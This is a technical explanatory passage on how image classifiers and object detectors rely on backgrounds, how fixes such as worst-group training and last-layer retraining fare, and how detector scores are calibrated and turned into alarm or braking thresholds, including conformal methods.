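CLAD keeps the ordinary photographs and adds a contrastive loss, which compares the features of different images. For a photograph *x* of a dog on grass, the positive example *x*⁺ is the same dog on a background from another class. The negative examples *x*⁻ are other objects on backgrounds taken from dog photographs. With *s* for the similarity between two sets of features, the added loss is

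$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.2. Suppose the only negative example is a cat on grass. If the dog's features have a similarity of 0.6 to those of the same dog on a beach and 0.8 to those of the cat, the loss is 1.31. If training changes these similarities to 0.9 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.03. The network can lower the loss only by making the features depend more on the animal than on the grass.

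CLAD matched the gain from training with random backgrounds and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also classified 31.3% of images with no object correctly, well above chance, so it still made some use of the background. Wang and colleagues caution that the models in their wider comparison differed in training data and supervision.

Another approach keeps the images and the loss for each example, but changes how training combines the losses. Ordinary training minimises the average over all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the examples into groups and minimised the average loss of the worst group:

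$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *n*<sub>g</sub> for the number of examples in group *g*, and ℓ for the loss on one example. The vehicle example has four groups:

| Group | Images | Loss using shape and road | Loss using shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle, road | 950 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| vehicle, no road | 50 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
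| no vehicle, road | 50 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| no vehicle, no road | 950 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Ordinary training produces a model that uses the road, because this lowers the average loss. But using the road raises the worst group's loss from 0.33 to 1.54, so worst-group training produces a model that ignores it. Accuracy in the two rare groups rises from 0% to 90%, while overall accuracy on images like those in the training set falls from 95% to 90%.

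The software keeps a weight for each group, raises it exponentially with the group's loss, and multiplies the group's gradients by that weight. If all four weights start at 0.25, one update with a step size of 1 raises the weight of each rare group to 0.41 and lowers the weight of each common group to 0.09.

A large network can defeat this method by memorising the training images. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and the formula has nothing left to correct. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on the CelebA faces was 41.1% with either kind of training. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large weights much more heavily. After they tuned these settings, the results were:

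| Dataset | Training | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ordinary | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds | every group sampled equally often | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds | worst-group | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | ordinary | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| CelebA | every group sampled equally often | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | worst-group | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Equal sampling gave most of the gain on both datasets. On a language task, however, it reduced worst-group accuracy slightly, while worst-group training raised it by 11 points.

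### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that fails on a waterbird in a forest may have learned no good features for the bird, or it may have learned them and given them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey:

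| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well once the misleading background was gone. The networks had learned useful features, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

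This suggests retraining only the last layer, which takes little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the rest of the network and replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. In the vehicle example, this would leave the shape's weight at 2.20 and reduce the road's from 2.94 to zero, the same solution as worst-group training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

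The bird features could have come from ImageNet pretraining, but networks trained from scratch gave similar results on images that joined a digit to a second picture, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments on simplicity bias. Even when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, retraining the last layer let a network use the second picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. Retraining failed when the digit always matched the label and the second picture was a small photograph of a car or truck. The network's features for the photograph were then too poor to recover, so simplicity bias can still prevent a network from learning harder features.

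Retraining only the last layer also reduced the preference for texture over shape less than training the whole network did. With the repainted ImageNet images, retraining the last layer raised the share of answers that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but the share was 81.4% when the whole network learned from those images. Retraining the last layer reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

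In a two-stage detector, retraining the final class layer could correct the weight given to the road but could not recover a pedestrian whose region the first stage had discarded. Researchers also do not fully understand why the method works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that it can help even when the retraining set has the same imbalance as the original data, but experiments did not support the paper's first explanation for this.

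### Unknown features and missing exceptions

To balance the groups, someone must first name the spurious feature and label it in at least some images. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) argue that these labels are expensive and cannot describe subtle cues, such as particular pixels. Their method looks for images of different classes that the network assigns to the same class, such as a car on a road and an empty road, both of which it labels "vehicle". It finds what the images' features have in common, then retrains the last layer so that this common part no longer predicts the class. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) instead retrain the last layer with more weight on the examples that the original network predicts poorly, since these are often the exceptions to the spurious correlation.

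Such methods still need some exceptions in the data. Roder and Schweighofer compared several methods on Waterbirds with and without them:

| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without |
|---|---|---|
| standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| worst-group training | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| last layer, balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| last layer, more weight on poor predictions | 78.6% | 22.2% |
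| background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

If the training images include no exceptions, only two of the four groups exist, and the background predicts the class correctly in both, so balancing them cannot show that the background is spurious. Swapping backgrounds creates the missing groups, but a developer has to know that the background is the problem, and swapping would not correct reliance on a wrong feature of the object itself.

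Worst-group training reached 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' trial but only 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer chose each final model by its overall accuracy, without using group labels. A published gain can therefore depend on using group labels to choose the model as well as to train it.

### Separating object and background in the network

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, changed the detector itself. The largest value in a max-pooling window can come from the background. Suppose a 3×3 window on the edge of a bicycle has five positions on the bicycle, with values 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, and four on a railing, with values 9, 1, 0 and 1. Max pooling outputs 9, which comes from the railing. Mask pooling uses an outline of the objects and averages only the side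 with more positions:

$$P = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n_F}\sum F_{ij}\,x_{ij} & \text{if } n_F \ge n_B \\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{n_B}\sum (1-F_{ij})\,x_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*F* is 1 on an object and 0 elsewhere, and *n*<sub>F</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> count the two kinds of position. The output for this window is 12/5 = 2.4. Son and colleagues replaced the one max-pooling layer in a ResNet-50 backbone and trained the detector on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5:

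| Test images | Max pooling | Mask pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 65.4 | 73.6 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| streets in Karlsruhe, from another dataset | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Cityscapes objects on random backgrounds | 43.1 | 59.8 |

Random backgrounds lowered the ordinary detector's score by 22 points and the modified detector's by 14. But the modified detector received the true object outlines during testing, which would not be available from a camera. When Son and colleagues made the outlines about 10% too large or too small, the modified detector's mAP on Cityscapes fell to between 64 and 66, about the same as the ordinary detector's. The outlines also give the network the objects' locations, so the gain may not come from separating the background. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary detector the same outlines as an extra input.

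Results also differed by class. Son and colleagues averaged an F1 measure over tests with altered backgrounds and found that it rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for people but fell from 0.76 to 0.70 for bicycles. They suggest that some classes may depend more on context than others.

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) classify the object and the full image separately, which keeps context available without mixing it into the object's features. A general detector proposes boxes, each with an objectness score *w*, and a classifier gives each crop a class with probability *p*. The system selects the crop with the highest *w* × *p*. If this product exceeds the full image's probability times the highest objectness score, the system uses the crop's class. Otherwise, it uses the full image's class.

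Suppose the best crop has an objectness of 0.8 and a class probability of 0.9, and the full image has a class probability of 0.7. Multiplying each probability by the objectness gives 0.72 for the crop and 0.56 for the full image, so the crop determines the prediction. If fog lowers the crop's probability to 0.4, its product falls to 0.32, and the full image determines the prediction instead, provided its own probability stays high enough.

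With ConvNeXt as the classifier, the results were:

| Test images | Full image | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

For the fungi, the researchers also trained the crop classifier on crops. Removing the surroundings reduced accuracy, perhaps because fungi often grow in characteristic places. The boxes were also less precise, which may have contributed. On rare backgrounds, cropping every photograph to its centre gave 76.7%, so much of the gain there may come from showing the animal larger.

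This system names one object per image, so its results do not show that a detector would benefit. Suppressing the background had a drawback, however, that may also apply to detectors. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, says that context can help detectors find camouflaged objects, though it found few papers on the subject.

### Larger pretraining and newer backbones

Pretraining on more images shows a model objects in more places, which might make it rely less on any one background. Janouskova and colleagues' results partly support this. ConvNeXt was 15.6 points less accurate on animals with rare backgrounds than on those with common ones, while the drop was 9.5 points for SigLIP2, which was trained on a much larger collection of images with text. But the two models also differ in architecture, and the creators of the animal dataset chose its backgrounds by how well CLIP, another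 image-and-text model, performed on them.

Roder and Schweighofer tested large models without training them on the task. CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.5%. Its overall accuracy was 60.0%, so it may also have had trouble with the categories "landbird" and "waterbird". Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background and did much worse without that instruction. On the hardest dog-breed test, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 79.9%, higher than that of any classifier trained for the task. The researchers attribute this partly to the many dog photographs in its pretraining data.

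*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) compares ten pretrained backbones on object retrieval (finding matching objects in other images). When only the object's pixels were visible, ConvNeXt-L kept 66% of its full-image accuracy, more than the transformer ViT-L. The backbones ranked nearly the same on a second dataset. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to the wide receptive fields of the deep layers.

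Direct evidence from detectors is scarce. In Son and colleagues' trial, the ordinary ResNet-50 detector started from weights trained on COCO and kept 66% of its mAP on random backgrounds. A detector with an EfficientNet backbone started from ImageNet weights and kept only 23%. Pretraining on boxes may have helped, but the two detectors also differ in architecture. In Zlotnikov and colleagues' background test, RF-DETR's misses rose more than YOLO26M's, so a newer backbone alone does not guarantee robustness to background changes. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to train the same detector from two sets of pretrained weights and test both versions on swapped backgrounds.

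## Measurements of whether a detector's score is a probability

A softmax classifier trained on cats and dogs has no output for unfamiliar objects, so its cat and dog probabilities sum to one even for a photograph of a litter bin. A cat probability of 0.95 means only that the cat logit is 2.9 higher than the dog logit. A softmax detector also has a background output, but this is learned from particular backgrounds, and an unfamiliar object may resemble a listed class more than any of those backgrounds.

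The training loss is lowest when the scores equal the class frequencies in the training data, but only measurement can show whether the scores match frequencies in new images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Calibration describes a group of boxes from a particular collection of images, not a single box. Calibrated scores aren't necessarily useful. If 70% of a detector's boxes are correct and every box has a score of 0.7, the detector is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct boxes from its false ones.

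### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort the boxes into groups with similar scores, called bins. In each bin, they compare the average score with the share of boxes that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

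Here *B*<sub>m</sub> is a bin, *n* is the total number of boxes, acc is the share correct and conf is the average score. Take 100 boxes in two bins:

| Boxes | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, is 0.15. It is more relevant than the ECE for a system that acts only on high scores.

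Errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin with an average score of 0.9 contains 50 car detections, all correct, and 50 pedestrian detections, 40 of them correct. The share of correct detections is also 0.9, so the gap is zero, although the pedestrian scores are too high.

Bins with few boxes can make a calibrated detector look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated detector has only ten boxes in a bin, all with scores of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10. With 1,000 boxes, the average gap falls to about 0.01. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) warns that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased and that researchers use many versions of the measure. ECE values from papers with different bins or test sets are therefore hard to compare.

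### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that newer classifiers were more accurate than older ones but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average score of LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, was close to its accuracy. The average score of a 110-layer ResNet was far above its accuracy.

Their explanation, which follows from the loss formula, is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the loss by raising its scores. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy loss on those images rose because the network's probabilities became less reliable.

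In experiments by Guo and colleagues, deeper and wider networks had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), as did networks trained with a smaller penalty on large weights. Networks that used batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training, were also worse calibrated. The researchers say they cannot claim that these factors cause the miscalibration.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the trained network unchanged and divides every logit by a single number *T* before softmax:

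$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The bicycle box from the training section had logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. With *T* = 2, they become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05:

| Output | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| bicycle | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| background | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The top probability falls from 0.66 to 0.50, but the order of the classes stays the same, so the network still mislabels the bicycle as a pedestrian. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images not used in training.

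Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins before and after temperature scaling:

| Network and dataset | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |

The method worked at least as well as more flexible ones on most of the image datasets tested, which suggests that most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence. However, adjusting every score with the same number cannot correct a detector whose scores are too high for distant pedestrians and too low for nearby cars.

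Temperature scaling is also limited in detectors that use a sigmoid for each class. A logit of zero gives a score of 0.5 at any temperature, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the same boxes after scaling. Platt scaling replaces the score with σ(*az* + *b*), where *z* is the logit and *b* can shift all the logits up or down. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible still, fits a step function that never decreases as the original score rises.

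### Later classifiers

Minderer and colleagues tested whether newer classifiers were still becoming less well calibrated by comparing 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and on altered or unusual images. Two of the most accurate families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, use no convolutions and were also among the best calibrated. BiT, a family of convolutional ResNets pretrained on large datasets, was well calibrated too, so convolution does not by itself make a network overconfident.

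More pretraining data made BiT more accurate but had no consistent effect on its calibration. After temperature scaling, one BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues speculate that architecture explains much of the remaining difference in calibration between model families.

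Accuracy and calibration generally got worse as blur, pixelation and similar damage to the images increased. Calibration declined more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other model families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current classifiers tend to be underconfident on images like their training images. Correcting the scores afterwards improved calibration on such images, but it helped less as images differed more from the training images, and eventually made calibration worse.

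Underconfidence may explain the harm. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time where it was developed, but its scores average 0.80, so its developer rescales them to average 0.90. In a new place, its accuracy is 70%. Its original scores would have averaged 0.75 there, but the rescaled ones average 0.86, so the correction has increased its overconfidence from 5 percentage points to 16. A developer therefore cannot assume that a network is overconfident, or that a correction made in one place will help in another.

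### Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with softmax produce scores close to 1 on some inputs very unlike their training data, even if the networks are well calibrated on ordinary images. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and that within each region every logit is a linear function of the input, *z*<sub>k</sub> = *v*<sub>k</sub>·*x* + *a*<sub>k</sub>.

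Now multiply every number in an input *x* by a factor α. Once α is large enough, the input stays in one region however much α grows. The difference between two logits there is

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

This difference grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. For example, with two classes, a difference that grows by 0.2 per unit of α, and constants of zero, the top probability is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only raises the α needed to reach the same score.

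The theorem requires piecewise linear layers, such as convolution, ReLU and pooling, which excludes a transformer's attention layers. It also requires that no two classes have the same weights *v* in any region. Under these conditions, it holds for almost every input *x*, as long as α can grow without limit.

The theorem shows that nothing in this kind of network makes scores fall as inputs move away from the training data. It doesn't show that a detector will give a high score to fog or an unfamiliar animal, because camera pixel values are bounded. A detector with sigmoid outputs can behave differently, because all its logits may become strongly negative. Every class score then approaches zero, and the detector returns no box.

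### When a detector's box counts as correct

A classifier's prediction is correct if the class matches the label. A detector's box also has to fit the object, so the detector's calibration depends on the required intersection over union (IoU). Suppose 100 boxes each have a score of 0.8 and the right class. If 80 reach an IoU of 0.5 and 55 reach 0.75, the scores are perfectly calibrated at the 0.5 threshold and 0.25 too high at the 0.75 threshold.

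Küppers and colleagues adapted ECE to detectors in 2020, as Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*. The adapted measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), compares the average score in each bin with the precision of the boxes in it:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{N_{\text{det}}}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

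*N*<sub>det</sub> is the number of boxes the detector returned. Küppers and colleagues also sorted boxes by size and position. This can reveal errors that cancel overall, such as small boxes scoring too high and large ones too low. It takes a lot of data, because ten bins for score, five for size and five for position make 250 bins, and each needs enough boxes to keep chance from producing large gaps.

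The result also depends on which boxes researchers count. Suppose the 100 boxes with an ECE of 0.09 come with another 900 that have an average score of 0.01, and nine of those 900 are correct. The extra boxes are perfectly calibrated, so the error over all 1,000 falls to 0.009, even though the boxes that a system would act on are no better calibrated.

According to Taylor, Picón and Dhakal's *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues showed in 2024 that common test procedures measure calibration on one set of boxes and accuracy on another. They instead measured both on the boxes that remain after the threshold, which are the ones a deployed system would use.

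Labels are another source of uncertainty. Campi and colleagues asked two experts to mark healthy organoids (small clusters of cells grown from patients' tumours). One expert marked about 60 per image and the other about 40, and their labels agreed with an F1 score of only 0.63, where 1 is perfect. A detector can therefore be well calibrated against one expert's labels and overconfident against the other's. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual calibration methods assume a single correct label for each example.

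Campi and colleagues trained separate models on each expert's labels and averaged their scores, counting a missing box as zero. If ten of the 20 models give an organoid a score of 0.8 and the other ten return no box, its combined score is 0.4. This group had a D-ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for a group of 20 models trained on randomly mixed labels. Detection accuracy was about the same for both groups. The test set had only 20 images, which the experts had labelled together.

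### Detectors in fog and other new conditions

A detector's scores can stay high in a new place while its accuracy falls. In the earlier vehicle example, average confidence was 84% and accuracy was 50%. Recalibration can improve the scores without improving the boxes. Taylor and colleagues report that Kuzucu and colleagues tested detectors on Cityscapes street scenes with artificial fog. Recalibrating with isotonic regression reduced the calibration error, using a measure that accounts for box position, from 18.5 to 10.0, but the boxes still fitted the objects less well in fog. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* that Kuzucu and colleagues also found that well-designed corrections after training could outperform methods that change the training itself.

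Temperature scaling with a single temperature doesn't always calibrate a detector. Zhang and colleagues gave an infrared person detector the measured temperature contrast between each target and its surroundings. Its ECE was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when they shuffled the contrasts among targets. Temperature scaling did not remove this difference. Their detector used an unusual loss designed to estimate uncertainty, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary detectors.

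A detector with calibrated scores can also miss many objects. In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues built what they called a self-aware detector, which rejects some images, calibrates its scores and sets a separate threshold for each class. Taylor and colleagues report its results when trained on one collection of street images and tested on another. Although a box needed an IoU of only 0.1 to count as correct, the version based on Faster R-CNN missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong. Precision and calibration both describe the returned boxes, so neither measures how many objects have no box.

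### Areas without a box

The half-hidden child in the street photograph at the start had no row in the detector's output, so there was no score to calibrate. Zlotnikov and colleagues likewise found in their background experiments that many lost objects had no candidate box. To plan a safe path, a car needs the probability that a stretch of road is clear, and ordinary detectors do not output that probability.

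Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, trained networks to output this probability. For every pixel, the network computes an intensity λ, which describes how densely object centres are expected there. Adding up the intensity over an area *A* gives the expected number of object centres in it. If the centres follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events, the probability that the area contains none is

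$$P(\text{no object centre in } A) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\right)$$

An area with an expected count of 0.05 has a 0.95 probability of being clear, and one with an expected count of 0.7 has a 0.50 probability. During training, the loss rises with the total intensity and falls with the intensity at each true centre. To reduce the loss, the network has to place high intensity where objects are and low intensity elsewhere.

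Riedlinger and colleagues tested predicted probabilities that an area is clear, using random rectangles in Cityscapes images. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, one version of their model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0029. The same architecture had an ECE of 0.2245 when trained in the usual way to label each pixel. For this second model, they calculated the probability that a rectangle was clear by multiplying the probabilities for all its pixels, as if these were independent. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 0.999 probability of being road, the product is only 0.37.

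A similar calculation gave an ECE of 0.9915 for both Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, another detector. This figure is less informative about the detectors than it seems, because the identical errors suggest that the calculation gave almost every rectangle a near-zero probability of being clear, when about 99% were clear. If so, a model that gave every rectangle a 99% probability of being clear would also have an ECE close to zero. Better evidence for the new method is that its probabilities stayed fairly close to the observed frequencies over the whole range, with some error in the middle.

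An area can contain part of a car without containing the car's centre. When the researchers asked whether any object's box overlapped the rectangle, the ECE on Cityscapes was higher, between about 0.05 and 0.12. Their models also detected objects less accurately, with an mAP of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN and 57% for CenterNet.

### From a score to an action

Someone has to decide which score is high enough to brake, sound an alarm or call a guard. Suppose a box is correct with probability *p*. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>, where *C*<sub>false</sub> is the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>, where *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

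$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad. Ultralytics' YOLO software defaults to 0.25, which would be right if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, so a developer who keeps the default accepts this ratio, perhaps without knowing it.

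The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose only 0.2% of boxes with a score of 0.02 contain pedestrians. With the same costs, braking for such a box has an expected cost of 0.998 and ignoring it 0.198, but the car would still brake under the rule. A low threshold therefore requires very low scores to be calibrated, and the usual summary figures barely reflect whether they are.

The definition of a "correct" detection should also match the action the detection is used for. Taylor and colleagues count a truck labelled "car" as correct, because confusing the two is not a safety problem. Similarly, a box that is badly placed by benchmark standards may still be accurate enough to justify braking.

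### How rarity changes the meaning of a score

Calibration also depends on how common the object is. Suppose a developer trains a gun detector on examples of which half are guns, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on similar examples. A score of 0.9 then means that guns produce this score nine times as often as other objects do. If the camera's surroundings contain fewer guns but this ratio stays the same, the same score means something different:

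| Share of examples that are guns | Odds before seeing the image | Odds at a score of 0.9 | Probability of a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 9 to 9,999 | 0.09% |

In the last row, about 1,100 harmless objects get this score for every gun that does. A box would need an original score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of containing a gun. To check scores that extreme, a developer would need tens of thousands of labelled boxes, because only one in 10,000 of them should be wrong.

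If the developer knows the new frequency, they can correct the score by adding a constant to its logit. A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, and the change in frequency adds ln(1/9,999) = −9.21. The new logit is −7.01, which corresponds to 0.09%. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because dividing a positive logit by a positive number never makes it negative. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant.

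The frequency in use is often unknown, however, and can differ between a school entrance and a shooting range. The objects may also differ. If visitors to one building often carry black umbrellas that look like rifles, the ratio of nine no longer holds, and correcting for frequency alone is not enough.

### Choosing a fire alarm's threshold

Two detectors with similar benchmark results can need very different thresholds. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested two public YOLO models on 4,306 images from D-Fire, a collection of photographs with fire, smoke, both or neither. An image's score was the highest score of any box in it, and the alarm sounded if that score reached the threshold.

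| | YOLOv8n | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| fire and smoke images missed at a threshold of 0.5 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| fire and smoke images missed at a threshold of 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| typical threshold for missing at most 5% | 0.277 | 0.420 |
| false alarms at that threshold | 2.3% | 1.4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed about twice as many fires as YOLOv5s. Both models distinguished images with fire from images without it very well, so the problem was mainly the threshold.

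The thresholds for the 5% target come from a conformal method. Such methods use labelled examples to limit how often a system makes a certain error, whether or not its scores are calibrated. Sandireddy took *n* images with fire or smoke, sorted their scores from lowest to highest, and used the score at position

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

as the threshold, where α is the largest acceptable miss rate. With 199 images and α = 0.05, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Now add a new fire image. If it comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined order. The alarm misses it only if its score is below the tenth-lowest of the original 199, and the probability of that is at most 10/200, or 5%.

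This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new images is equally likely. It places no conditions on the detector, so even a very poor one can meet the target, but only with a very low threshold and many false alarms. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, make a similar point about systems that choose among actions. They note that a guarantee that every permitted action is safe holds trivially if the system permits no actions.

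Sandireddy tested the method 200 times by choosing the threshold on a random half of the images and measuring errors on the other half. The average miss rate stayed at or just below each of the three targets, 10%, 5% and 1%. But at the 1% target, false alarms rose to between 7% and 22%, depending on the model and on how it combined its boxes. Some fires had no box scoring even 0.001, so the method could meet a strict target only by lowering the threshold until many harmless images set off the alarm.

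The guarantee covers fire and smoke images as a group, not each kind separately. At the 5% target, the two models missed about 8% to 9% of the images with smoke alone, but offset this by missing fewer of the easier images. Smoke is often the earliest sign of a fire, so an early-warning system may need a separate threshold for it.

Random halves of one collection are exchangeable by design, and Sandireddy noticed near-duplicates among the missed images. The trial therefore checks the calculation but doesn't test the method on a new camera. One advantage of the method is that the miss rate stays the same if fires become rarer but look the same, because the threshold depends only on images with fire or smoke. However, a smaller share of alarms are then real. With YOLOv8n at the 5% target, only about 0.4% of alarms are real if one image in 10,000 shows a fire.

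### Driving thresholds and changing weather

An image from a car usually contains several objects, so a miss is no longer a simple yes or no. Conformal risk control extends the method to such cases by limiting an average loss, such as the share of objects missed in each image. Taylor and colleagues apply it to YOLOv8x by choosing the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

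Here *R̂* is the average share of objects missed in *n* labelled images. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, *R̂* can be at most 19.2%. The margin allows for the possibility that the detector misses every object in the new image. If the new image is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the expected share of missed objects is at most 20%.

Weather violates this assumption because fog can last for hours, so the next image is not a random draw from a mix of conditions. Taylor and colleagues tested thresholds meant to miss at most 20% of objects on DAWN, a collection of traffic images in bad weather. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand missed between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. On BDD100K, a larger collection of driving images, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects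 at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

The separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather, but the researchers' camera-based methods did not reliably recognise fog. How much the guarantee weakens generally depends on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones, which is usually unknown.

Some conformal guarantees apply only to objects the detector has found. Taylor and colleagues describe methods that guarantee how well boxes enclose those objects. If a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians and its boxes enclose 54 of those 60, a 90% guarantee holds, even though 46 of the 100 pedestrians have no box enclosing them.

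Taylor and colleagues also propose letting users choose λ, the number of false alarms they accept to avoid one miss. The system keeps a box if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is the cost rule above with λ equal to *C*<sub>miss</sub>/*C*<sub>false</sub>. A separate model, trained on labelled driving images, estimates this probability from the box's score, size, surroundings and other detector outputs.

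On new images from BDD100K, these probabilities had an ECE of only 0.11 percentage points. They were too low in DAWN's fog images, where 17% of the boxes with a probability near 9.1%, the cut-off for λ = 10, were real. Some of the boxes just below the cut-off were therefore probably worth keeping. The full comparison with other methods is planned but not yet done.

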